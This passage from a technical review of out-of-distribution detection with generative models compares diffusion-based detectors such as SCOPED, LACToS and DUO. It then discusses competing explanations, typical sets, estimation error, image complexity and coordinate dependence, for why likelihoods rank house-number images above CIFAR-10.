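where f is the velocity along the path. Every step of the path needs another evaluation of the network, and every evaluation needs the trace of a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of derivatives for a CIFAR-sized image. Hutchinson's estimator avoids building the matrix J. It draws a random vector v with independent entries of +1 or −1 and computes vᵀJv, whose average over many draws is the trace. The length of the path remains a problem. Barkley and colleagues list the cost of a diffusion likelihood as 1,000 network evaluations per image.

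A diffusion model's likelihood is not worth computing for use as a detector by itself. In the same comparison, flagging low-likelihood inputs gave an AUROC of 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, as bad as with flows. Most diffusion detectors therefore use the gradient, the path or the quality of the denoised image.

### SCOPED: the gradient against the curvature

SCOPED, the method of Barkley and colleagues, compares the squared gradient of the log-density with its curvature:

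T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x), with κ(x) = −tr ∇² log p(x).

For any sufficiently smooth density that vanishes at infinity, the numerator and denominator have the same average over samples. This follows from integration by parts:

∫ p tr(∇² log p) dx = −∫ ∇p · ∇ log p dx = −∫ p ‖∇ log p‖² dx.

It is the simplest case of the identity behind the kernelized Stein discrepancy test. Barkley and colleagues conjecture that in high dimensions T is close to 1 for nearly every typical input, not just on average. This is true for a standard Gaussian, where T = ‖x‖²/d. T is then zero at the centre, and its standard deviation is only 0.026 in 3,072 dimensions. In that case SCOPED is equivalent to the annulus test, and it can't detect an unfamiliar source whose samples lie at distance √d from the centre.

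In practice, the usual value of T depends on the dataset, the model and the noise level. SCOPED therefore computes T for ordinary images, fits a kernel density estimate to the values, and flags inputs whose values are rare. It does this at two noise levels, step 1 and step 300 of the noising process, and keeps the more anomalous result. Each level requires one pass through the network and one derivative along a random direction, which takes about as much compute as another pass.

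The table compares AUROCs, and its last column gives the average over nine dataset pairs. DiffPath measures the path along which a diffusion model moves an image, and MSMA uses gradients at several noise levels.

| Method | Network passes | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality, Glow | 1 | 0.870 | 0.548 | 0.634 | 0.832 |
| DoSE, Glow | 1 | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.949 | 0.928 |
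| Low likelihood, diffusion | 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.521 | 0.814 | 0.652 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.957 | 0.615 | 0.910 | 0.928 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.998 | 0.918 |
| SCOPED | about 4 | 0.814 | 0.477 | 0.925 | 0.892 |

SCOPED needs little compute for a diffusion method, but on average it is less accurate than DoSE from 2020. Its advantage over typicality comes entirely from the three pairs with CelebA as the familiar set, where SCOPED averages 0.960 and typicality 0.762. On the other six pairs, typicality averages 0.867 and SCOPED 0.860.

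CelebA is also the dataset the diffusion model was trained on. Barkley and colleagues used this one model of faces for every row, even when CIFAR-10 or SVHN was the familiar set. There is no reason to expect a CIFAR-10 photograph to be typical under a model of faces, so the argument that T should be near 1 doesn't apply to it. On those pairs, T is just a useful feature of an image, and the density estimate learns which values are ordinary.

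Two choices have a large effect on individual pairs. Using step 200 instead of step 300 lowers the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.940 to 0.285. SCOPED also multiplies T by the sign of the sum of the gradient's components. Barkley and colleagues introduced this factor to resolve a sign ambiguity, but the derivation above doesn't require it. Removing it raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.468 to 0.863 and lowers that for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.924 to 0.602. The average changes much less, from 0.892 to 0.870.

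Barkley and colleagues also tried SCOPED on records of simulated robots. It perfectly separated a standing robot from a walking one, and did the same for two controllers trained on the same task from different random seeds, though a user might not want to treat that difference as OOD.

### Typicality of image regions

An anomaly, such as a tumour in a scan, may fill only a small part of an otherwise ordinary image. In *LACToS*, Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues (2026) apply the typicality test to regions of an image and judge each region in the context of its surroundings, because a dark patch can be normal anatomy in one part of a CT scan and a tumour in another.

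They divide the image into superpixels, small groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours. A 256 × 256 image yields about 2,600 of them, with 25 pixels each. If q is the distribution of plausible pixel values in a region given the rest of the image, the score of a region with n pixels is

| −(1/n) Σ log q(xⱼ) − H(q) |.

This is the batch test applied to pixels instead of images. It treats the pixels in a region as independent draws from q, although neighbouring pixels can't be strictly independent.

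Ideally, a diffusion model would erase each region and fill it in several times to show what belongs there. That would take thousands of runs per image, so LACToS uses one set of reconstructions for all regions:

1. Add noise to the whole test image several times.
2. Use a diffusion model trained on ordinary images to draw a plausible clean image from each noisy copy.
3. Collect the values that these reconstructions give to the pixels of each region, along with a few features from a pretrained network, and build a histogram.
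4. Use the histogram as q to calculate the region's score.

If too little noise is added, the anomaly survives into the reconstructions and looks normal, but too much noise makes the model lose the context. Hong and colleagues bound the error by ασ + βσ^(−γ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, but the constants are unknown, so the bound can't be used to choose σ.

The table gives results for single pixels, alongside the best score from six competing detectors on each measure. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are truly anomalous, averaged over thresholds.

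| Task | AUROC: LACToS | AUROC: best other | Average precision: LACToS | Average precision: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tumours in CT scans | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.432 | 0.316 |
| Scars and prosthetics on faces | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.118 | 0.080 |
| Scissors in X-rays of luggage | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The AUROCs are high partly because they don't reflect how rare anomalous pixels are. On the luggage scans, an average precision of 0.057 means that nearly all flagged pixels are false alarms, for both LACToS and its competitors. The competitors were designed for industrial defects, where LACToS can perform worse than specialised methods. The comparison also doesn't show whether typicality helps, since a low-likelihood rule on the same histograms might do as well.

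### Fusing encoders by the smallest p-value

Other recent detectors run a diffusion model on the output of an encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into a vector of features. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) trained diffusion models for three encoders on CIFAR-10. The AUROCs below use normalised features.

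| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

Each encoder is best at one kind of shift, and a user doesn't know in advance which kind will occur. Bhuyan therefore converts each log-likelihood to a p-value and keeps the smallest, first between the normalised and raw versions of each encoder's features and then across encoders. The smaller of two independent uniform p-values averages 1/3 instead of 1/2, so the method uses held-out data to convert each minimum back to a p-value before comparing encoders. The fused detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 on each of four benchmarks.

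Bhuyan proves that the fused detector has at least the power of the best encoder when both use the same threshold, but this does not always hold when both have the same false positive rate. With three independent tests, an overall false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 0.33% for each. Suppose that OOD inputs shift one encoder's statistic by three standard deviations and don't affect the others. At a 1% false positive rate, that encoder alone has a power of 75% and the fused detector has 62%, but using one encoder requires guessing in advance which one the inputs will affect.

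These p-values come from the low-likelihood rule, not from typicality, so an input with an unusually high likelihood is accepted as in-distribution. Even so, DINOv2 alone reaches 0.963 on CIFAR-100, where the typicality test on Glow's pixel likelihoods scored 0.548. Most of that difference must come from the encoder, because typicality was meant to improve on the low-likelihood rule used here.

### Reconstruction error and its reversal

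Many diffusion detectors add noise to an image, remove it with the model, and measure the difference from the original. Ordinary images should have the smaller error. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain why this can fail even with a perfect model. At a given noise level, they split the average error on an unfamiliar source Q minus that on the training source P into two parts:

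(uncertainty about clean images from Q − uncertainty about clean images from P) + mismatch.

Uncertainty here means the variance that remains once the noisy image is known. The mismatch is never negative, but the bracket is negative when images from Q are easier to denoise, and it can outweigh the mismatch. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition for likelihoods has the same form, with entropy in place of uncertainty and divergence in place of mismatch. Simple images can therefore still look more ordinary than the training data when reconstruction error replaces likelihood.

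DUO adds a second signal to reconstruction error by nudging the noisy image in random directions and measuring how strongly an intermediate layer of the network responds. Its score is a weighted average of the two standardised signals, with weights chosen using only ordinary data. Javid and colleagues report an average AUROC about six percentage points above the strongest baseline, at more than 30 times the speed of EigenScore. EigenScore is a recent diffusion detector, so these figures don't measure the gain over a typicality test.

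In a weighted average, an unusually low value of one signal can offset an unusually high value of the other. For example, if an OOD image has a reconstruction error two standard deviations below the mean and a sensitivity three above it, the average with equal weights is 0.5. About 24% of ordinary images would exceed that if the two signals were independent and normal. Fisher's method would give the same image a p-value of about 0.01, because an unusually low error adds almost nothing to X² and can't reduce it.

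## Is the typical set the right explanation for the failures of likelihood?

Nalisnick and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the failure that their 2019 test was meant to repair. They suggested that images of house numbers lie where the model's density is high but the total probability is small, in which case the model itself may be sound.

The test can be useful even if this explanation is wrong, because it can catch an OOD input whatever made the input's likelihood unusual. An AUROC of 0.870 on SVHN is therefore evidence that the test works, but hardly evidence about why likelihood fails.

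The typical-set explanation also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is only about the trained model, and few people dispute it, since flows trained on CIFAR-10 don't generate house numbers. The stronger version is about the true distribution of the training data. If it is right, even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a high density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue against the stronger version in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They note that the 2019 paper discusses the model's typical set without mentioning estimation error, and that later authors applied the idea to the data distribution.

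### What follows if the supports overlap

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it gives non-zero probability or density. If a perfect model of CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images a high likelihood, the two supports would overlap, and the source of CIFAR-10 could in principle produce a house number. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath derive two consequences that they find implausible.

One objection is that no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly, because some images could have come from either. This objection is weak, since the unavoidable error may be tiny. For example, two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, centred on the origin with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, have the same support. But their samples lie at distances of about 55.4 and 27.7 from the origin, so a detector that measures this distance would practically never make a mistake. For continuous data, the proposition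 can also be false. If P is uniform on a square and Q is uniform on a line segment inside it, a test that flags exactly the points on the segment never errs, because P produces such points with probability zero.

The other consequence is that a wrong model could detect OOD inputs better than a perfect one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two known distributions uses the ratio p(x)/q(x). The low-likelihood rule is therefore the most powerful test against Q when it is applied to a wrong model whose density is proportional to this ratio, but generally not when it is applied to the true density p(x).

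Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found an example with real networks. They treated a published Glow model as the true distribution, so they knew its density exactly, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted those samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true density. Yet the low-likelihood rule separated CelebA faces from the samples slightly better under the second model (AUROC 0.98) than under the true density (0.96).

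This is odd but not contradictory. The likelihood under P contains no information about Q, so a more accurate p need not give a better ranking, and defenders of typicality hold that density alone is the wrong statistic. The case against overlap rests more on ordinary judgement. We wouldn't expect the source of CIFAR-10 to produce a house number however many images we drew. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath acknowledge that the assumption of no overlap can't be tested.

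### Many sets hold almost all the mass

The usual argument for the typical set is that it is small yet contains nearly every sample, so an input outside it is suspicious. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that many other sets have the same two properties. They give the example of a long sequence of independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 75%.

Among sequences of 100 independent bits that are each 1 with probability 0.75, the all-ones sequence is the most probable, but it isn't typical, because typical sequences contain about 75 ones. A typical sequence, such as 75 ones followed by 25 zeros, is 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) times less probable. If we replace that sequence in the typical set with the all-ones sequence, the new set has the same size and a slightly higher probability, but a test that uses it accepts the all-ones sequence and rejects the typical one.

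The members of the typical set are nearly equally probable, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath see no reason why OOD detection should need that property.

The same is true of the Gaussian shell. In 3,072 dimensions, the ball inside the shell, up to distance 53, has about e^(−277) of the volume of the ball of radius 58, and including it would not noticeably change the accepted set's size or probability. Neither criterion can therefore determine whether to reject the centre. A user who rejects it needs some belief about which OOD inputs are likely, such as that a broken camera is more likely to return a flat grey image than one particular pattern of noise.

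### No test wins against every alternative

That belief is unavoidable, according to a theorem in the same paper. A test for single inputs computes a number φ(x) from each input x and uses only that number to decide whether to flag x. Suppose a source Q differs from P, but φ(x) has the same distribution under both. The test then flags inputs from Q and P at the same rate, whatever the threshold, so its power equals its false positive rate. Such a Q exists unless φ(x) almost always identifies x uniquely. The theorem holds even when P is known perfectly.

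Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath illustrate this with a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. One alternative source draws a point from the Gaussian and, if its coordinates have opposite signs, flips the sign of the second. Another moves each point to the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal. Both keep the point's distance from the origin, which alone determines its likelihood, so neither the low-likelihood rule nor the typicality test can detect either source. Checking whether the coordinates are equal would detect the second source, but that test would miss other sources.

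They add that the typicality test is no better than chance whenever the likelihood is no better than chance. This is true here, where the likelihoods have identical distributions, but not if "chance" only means an AUROC of 0.5, because a wider spread of likelihoods can still give the typicality test an advantage.

The theorem doesn't favour either explanation of the SVHN failure. But it limits what a benchmark can establish, because a test that performs best on one collection of OOD datasets must perform worse than another test on some other collection.

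### How a small error can reverse the ranking

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath propose that the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data have disjoint supports, and that the models wrongly assign density to out-of-distribution inputs, whose true density under the training distribution is zero. This seems hard to reconcile with the models' ability to generate good images, so Zhang et al. constructed an example in which a nearly perfect generator still assigns higher likelihood to out-of-distribution inputs than to in-distribution ones.

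Let P be uniform over a million images and Q uniform over 10,000 different ones. A perfect model of P gives each image in P a probability of one in a million and each image in Q zero. Suppose a model instead spreads 1% of its probability evenly over Q and the rest evenly over P. Each image in P then gets 0.99 in a million, while each image in Q gets 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, so every image in Q is more likely under the model than every image in P.

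| Images in Q | Probability moved to Q | Each image in P (per million) | Each image in Q (per million) | Loss in average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 nats |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.0001 nats |

The smaller Q is, the smaller the error that reverses the ranking. In the last row, only one generated image in 10,000 would come from Q.

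The reversal here is tiny, whereas SVHN images exceeded CIFAR-10 images by about 2,290 nats in 2018. But the same construction can produce a gap of that size. With 1% of the probability moved, the gap in log-likelihood is approximately

log |P| − log |Q| + log 0.01,

where |P| and |Q| are the numbers of images in the two supports. A gap of 2,290 nats therefore requires P to contain more images than Q by a factor with about 1,000 digits. The loss on ordinary data would still be only 0.01 nats per image, or about 0.000005 bits per dimension, which is invisible in published results.

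Such factors are possible for images. There are about 17 million single-colour images, while the number of all possible 32 × 32 colour images has about 7,400 digits. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that there could similarly be far fewer smooth images, like those in SVHN, than textured ones, like those in CIFAR-10, though they can't measure the two supports.

Maximum-likelihood training does little to prevent this kind of error. The loss rises sharply if a model gives near-zero probability to training images, but hardly at all if it puts a little probability elsewhere. In a related result, Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, there is another density that agrees with the first on every training image but is as high as one likes on the OOD images. Both densities therefore have the same training likelihood.

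On this account, the typicality test corrects for a known type of model error. If the model gives some OOD inputs too much density, their likelihoods are further from the training average than those of ordinary inputs, so the test detects them, and explaining why it does so doesn't require typical sets.

### A geometric version of the argument

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) also think that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are disjoint, but they reject poor model fit as the cause. They found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own generated samples lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. A model fits its own samples perfectly by definition, so the reversed ranking can occur without a mismatch between the model and the in-distribution data.

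This is good evidence for the weaker version of the typical-set explanation, but it doesn't refute the estimation-error argument. In the example with a million images, 99% of the model's samples come from P, and each of them is less likely than any image in Q. A small error of this kind would produce what Kamkari and colleagues observed. They also accept that a good model can be wrong in a region of very small volume, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call that a poor fit.

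Their own explanation is that simple images vary in fewer directions. The local intrinsic dimension of a point is the number of directions in which one can move from it without leaving the high-density region. In their three-dimensional example, ordinary data form a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. OOD data form a thin thread, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two. If the model assigns the thread a small probability δ, the density at the thread's centre is about δσ/ε times that at the sheet's centre. With invented values of σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁷ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the thread is ten times as dense, but the model would generate a point on it only about once in a million samples.

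This explains why the failure is asymmetric. If a model assigned high density to data that vary in more directions than the training data, it would also assign them a lot of probability and so would generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues turned the idea into a detector that flags an input if its likelihood or its estimated dimension is low. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.063 to 0.936. The comparison somewhat favors the detector, because its ROC curve uses the best pair of thresholds at each false positive rate, and a user couldn't find those pairs without OOD examples.

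### Flows learn to predict neighbouring pixels

An account based on estimation error should also say why the errors favour house numbers over, for example, random noise. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the answer inside flows such as Glow and RealNVP, which consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, x_id, unchanged and transforms the other part, x_change:

y = (x_change + t) · exp(s).

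A small network calculates the shift t and the scale s from x_id. The layer adds the sum of its s values to the log-likelihood, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies y, which lowers the density of the latent code unless x_change + t is close to zero. The layer therefore achieves a high likelihood by predicting the hidden pixels (x_change) from the visible ones (x_id) and subtracting the prediction.

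With the usual checkerboard pattern, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and in nearly all structured images, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Kirichenko and colleagues found that layers trained only on clothing accurately predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits.

They then hid the top or bottom half of the image instead, so that neighbouring pixels gave little help. The first layer predicted the missing half poorly, but later layers reproduced it almost perfectly, even for digits, though no network trained on clothing could infer the top of a digit from its bottom. The researchers concluded that the first layer had stored information about one half of the image in the other half, where the next layer could use it.

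To test this account, they narrowed the small networks so that less information could pass through. The standard RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST gave digits higher likelihoods than clothing. With a bottleneck of 100, 50 or 10 numbers, it gave clothing higher likelihoods. The narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of digits without changing that of clothing. The change helped less with a model trained on CelebA, which still gave SVHN slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

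### Likelihood follows image complexity

Neighbouring pixels are easiest to predict in images with large patches of one colour, so this account fits an earlier finding that simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* measures an image's complexity as its file size after lossless compression. Across many datasets, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST.

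A controlled experiment supports the view that simpler images receive higher likelihoods because they are simpler. Serrà and colleagues took random noise, averaged it over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels on a side, and scaled the result back to full size. The log-likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose steadily with block size, although none of the images resembled a photograph.

They then subtracted the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension. For Glow, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 0.083 to 0.950 against SVHN and from 0.582 to 0.736 against CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison used CIFAR-10 training images, and the corrected score also separated held-out CIFAR-10 images from those training images with an AUROC of 0.618.

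Correcting likelihood for complexity can make detection worse when unfamiliar images are more complex than the training data. With a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.987 for the low-likelihood rule and 0.771 for the corrected score. Complexity thus accounts for much of the variation in likelihood, but correcting for it also removes information that helps the low-likelihood rule detect these images.

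Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) studied this effect in the latent space in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*. They made CIFAR-10 photographs simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, or more complex by adding noise, and ran them through five flow designs. Simpler images had latent codes in denser regions, which are closer to the origin when the latent distribution is Gaussian. In the three designs whose volume term can vary, that term was also larger for simpler images.

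This could explain why SVHN passes the annulus test. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide suggest that a flow tends to send unfamiliar images outside the shell, while simplicity pulls them inwards, and that SVHN happens to land on the shell. Their results for block-averaged noise fit this explanation well. The table gives the AUROC of the annulus test for a flow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Side of each block in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
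|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.573 | 0.369 | 0.917 | 0.964 | 1.000 |

The test detects the most complex and the simplest images but fails on those in between, as expected if the codes move inwards through the shell. SVHN falls in this middle range, and the test fails on it too, with an AUROC of 0.479.

Their mathematical argument is weaker than the experiments. It rests on the inequality

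(ε²/L²)(1 − Pr(B)) ≤ C₁ exp(complexity),

where B is a small ball of radius ε around the code, Pr(B) is its probability under the Gaussian, L limits how much the flow stretches distances there, and C₁ is a constant. The inequality is meant to force simple images into regions where Pr(B) is large. But in 3,072 dimensions a small ball has almost no probability anywhere, even at the origin, so 1 − Pr(B) is always close to 1 and only L can adjust.

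Complexity affects likelihoods in diffusion models as well as in flows. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that it strongly affects the part of the likelihood bound that comes from low noise levels.

Some of the variation in likelihood may also come from the photographs themselves. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* that an image's probability and local dimension both vary significantly with its content, and that their estimates didn't depend on which images they used for training. If so, ordinary photographs lack the nearly equal likelihoods that members of a typical set should have.

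### One pair of datasets under several models

The explanations predict different results when the model changes and the data stay the same. If the true density of CIFAR-10 is high at SVHN's images of house numbers, every accurate model of CIFAR-10's pixels should assign higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. If the cause is estimation error, the ranking should depend on the model's design. The table gives the AUROC of the low-likelihood rule for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

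| Model | AUROC | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariate Gaussian | 0.02 | Wang and colleagues |
| VAE with a 64-number code | 0.09 | Wang and colleagues |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | Wang and colleagues |
| RealNVP | 0.060 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Diffusion model | 0.064 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.919 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| RealNVP on features from a pretrained classifier | 0.733 | Kirichenko and colleagues |

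The normalized autoencoder is an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised density directly. It works on the same pixels as the first five models and ranks the two datasets correctly. A defender of the stronger typical-set claim can reply that this model's density is the inaccurate one, since its designers built it for OOD detection, with some loss of sample quality.

That reply is harder to make about the bottleneck experiment. Two versions of RealNVP were trained on the same clothing images and gave them similar likelihoods, but one ranked digits above clothing and the other ranked them below. They can't both be right about the density of digits. Fit to the training data therefore doesn't determine the ranking, which depends on the network's design. Complexity alone doesn't predict this difference either, because the digits were equally simple for both versions.

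A model's design can determine which OOD datasets receive lower likelihoods than the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA. The model separated the two clearly, so it had enough capacity, but it still assigned SVHN likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10.

Coupling layers can't fully explain the failures, though, because the first three models in the table and the diffusion model have none. The Gaussian isn't even a neural network. Like flows, these models probably assign higher likelihood to images whose pixels are easy to predict from one another, which a Gaussian can do through linear correlations alone. If so, estimation error explains why the density is wrong away from the data, and local correlation explains whether it is too high or too low there.

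In terms of the entropy decomposition, the remaining dispute is whether the divergence of SVHN from the true CIFAR-10 distribution is smaller than the entropy gap between them. The divergence is infinite if their supports are disjoint, and nobody has a way to measure it.

### Can a sound model fail the likelihood test?

Wang and colleagues doubt that a model is bad just because its likelihoods fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Their white-noise test often succeeded with models whose likelihoods had failed, so those models contained information that distinguished the datasets. They also cite the Gaussian's failure as a sign that the problem comes from high-dimensional probability and isn't specific to deep networks. This argument is weaker, because a Gaussian is a poor model of photographs and could fail for that reason.

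For more direct evidence, they trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution, which let them calculate a lower bound on the true log-likelihood of any image. They created outliers by setting half of the VAE's latent code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of its Gaussian. These outliers had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, as the typical-set argument predicts.

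They then trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on 80,000 samples from the VAE. Both gave the outliers higher likelihoods on the whole, which in this case was correct. But the energy-based model's likelihoods for outliers and ordinary samples overlapped much more than the true likelihoods did. Ranking the models by how low a likelihood they gave outliers would have favored the energy-based model, even though it was less accurate in that region.

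A sound model can therefore fail the likelihood test, and a model can do better on the test because it is wrong. This example does not show whether the same thing happens with SVHN. The VAE can generate images from half-zeroed codes, so these outliers lie inside its support by construction, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath deny that house numbers lie inside the support of CIFAR-10.

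## How much does the result depend on how the data are represented?

A density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data, and so does every test that uses log-likelihoods. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the low-likelihood rule and the typicality test can therefore fail even with a perfect model, and even in low dimensions.

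Converting a photograph of a cat to another format, or encrypting it, loses no information if the change is invertible, so a good classifier with unlimited data should give the same answer for both versions. Le Lan and Dinh ask the same of an anomaly detector, but densities don't meet this requirement. An invertible change of coordinates f alters the log-density by −log |det ∂f/∂x|, the counterpart of a flow's volume term, so the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. A linear map, such as a change of units, shifts every log-density by the same constant, which cancels when the typicality test subtracts its reference value. A nonlinear map can shift some inputs' log-densities more than others, which can change which inputs look anomalous.

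### A cube in which every input is typical

The extreme case is a map that spreads the data evenly over a cube. For a single variable, the map is the cumulative distribution function, which replaces each value by the share of the data below it. For several variables, the map treats them in order and uses the distribution of each one given those before it:

z_j = Pr(X_j ≤ x_j | x₁, …, x_{j−1}).

This is the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement. It is continuous and invertible if the density is positive everywhere on a convex region, and its output is uniform on the unit cube. Every input then has the same log-density, as in the earlier example of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The typicality statistic is therefore zero for any input and any batch size, so no threshold can separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones.

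For the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the map applies Φ to each coordinate. The origin, whose negative log-density differed from the entropy by 1,536 nats, becomes the point whose coordinates all equal 0.5, where the deviation is zero. A test of the coordinates themselves would still easily detect 3,072 identical values, but the density no longer reflects this pattern.

Other maps can make chosen inputs look anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh prove that stretching only the last coordinate can give the points any new densities that vary continuously and stay above some positive number. Suppose a map gives a density of 0.1 to a region that holds 5% of ordinary data, and a density of 1 to everything else. The entropy is then 0.05 × log 10, or 0.12 nats. The negative log-density differs from the entropy by 2.19 nats for points in the chosen region and by 0.12 for all others, so both the low-likelihood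 rule and the single-input typicality test flag the chosen region.

The result can still depend on the representation when the distribution is fixed in advance. In two or more dimensions, there is always an invertible map that swaps the densities of one ordinary point and one anomalous point while leaving the distribution unchanged. The map takes the data to a uniform distribution on the cube, rotates a small region so that the two points trade places, and then reverses the first step. The rotation preserves volume, so the uniform distribution stays uniform. This affects tests on a flow's latent noise, because even a flow whose codes are perfectly Gaussian could put an ordinary image's code at the centre and an anomalous image's code on the shell.

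### Are pixel values the natural coordinates?

One could object that nobody stores photographs in such coordinates. Constructing the cube's coordinates requires already knowing the data distribution, whereas pixel values come from the camera and correspond to something people can see.

Le Lan and Dinh constructed an example in ordinary pixel space. They drew 15,625 pixels from a mixture of three colours, each spread evenly over a box of red, green and blue values.

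| Colour | Range of each channel | Share of pixels | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black shades | 0 to 10 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| White | 255 to 256 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| One dark grey | 10 to 11 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

(The paper gives the share of white as 1001⁻³, but its densities are correct only if the share is 1/1001.) A viewer sees a black picture with about 16 white specks and would call the specks anomalous, but white has the same density as black because it occupies a thousandth of the volume. Both density tests therefore accept white and reject only the grey, which a viewer would hardly notice. The example is less decisive than it looks, because the grey is ten times rarer than the white. It mainly shows that density in pixel space doesn't measure visual contrast.

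Everyday image formats give a harder test, because there is more than one natural choice. Image files usually store brightness v, on a scale from 0 to 1, as roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light that reached the sensor. The light itself, u = v^2.2, is at least as natural a quantity as the stored value. Switching from v to u changes the log-density of an image by

−Σ log(2.2 vⱼ^1.2).

If every v is about 0.2 in a dark image and about 0.8 in a bright one, the switch raises the dark image's log-density relative to the bright one's by 3,072 × 1.2 × log 4, or about 5,100 nats. This is more than twice the 2,290 nats by which SVHN's log-density exceeded CIFAR-10's in 2018. Two reasonable choices of representation could therefore lead to completely different sets of typical images, even with a perfect model.

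The same calculation suggests that coordinates don't explain the SVHN failure itself. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average image, so the switch should move both sets by similar amounts. PixelCNN also assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values instead of densities, and relabelling those values wouldn't change the probabilities, yet it still gives SVHN images higher probabilities than CIFAR-10 images. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their argument doesn't apply directly to discrete data, but point out that someone has to choose how to divide the data into discrete values. For photographs, this means choosing how to round brightness, and for text, it includes choosing how to split the text into tokens.

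Le Lan and Dinh's argument also assumes that the training density is positive everywhere. An input with zero density has zero density in any coordinates, so the argument does not rule out the estimation-error explanation, according to which images of house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes the supports overlap. This is correct, but the noise changes the distribution, and whether to add it is part of the dispute.

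The ratio of two densities, p(x)/r(x), is the same in every coordinate system, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The user does have to choose the background distribution r explicitly. Bishop had already interpreted his 1994 rule as such a ratio with a uniform r. A density that is uniform in pixel values is not uniform in light intensity, so choosing coordinates for that rule implicitly chooses r.

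### The question that a density answers

Li and colleagues reach the same ratio from another direction. A user wants to know how probable it is that x came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule,

odds that x is OOD = prior odds × p(x | OOD) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of ordinary data. A generative model supplies only the denominator. Their illustration has ordinary data from a Gaussian with mean 0, OOD data from one with mean 2, and a Gaussian model with mean μ, all with variance 1. The model fits best at μ = 0, where the low-likelihood rule has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ towards minus infinity raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible, while the fit becomes infinitely bad.

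Most of their paper is about classifiers, and they argue that methods based on a classifier's uncertainty or features also address the wrong question. But they also argue that typicality "has very similar pathologies compared to density". Their example is again the high-dimensional Gaussian. The origin is atypical if one measures the length of x, but typical if one measures the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for ordinary samples. They see no obvious reason to prefer length. The definition of the typical set gives a reason, but it uses the density, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

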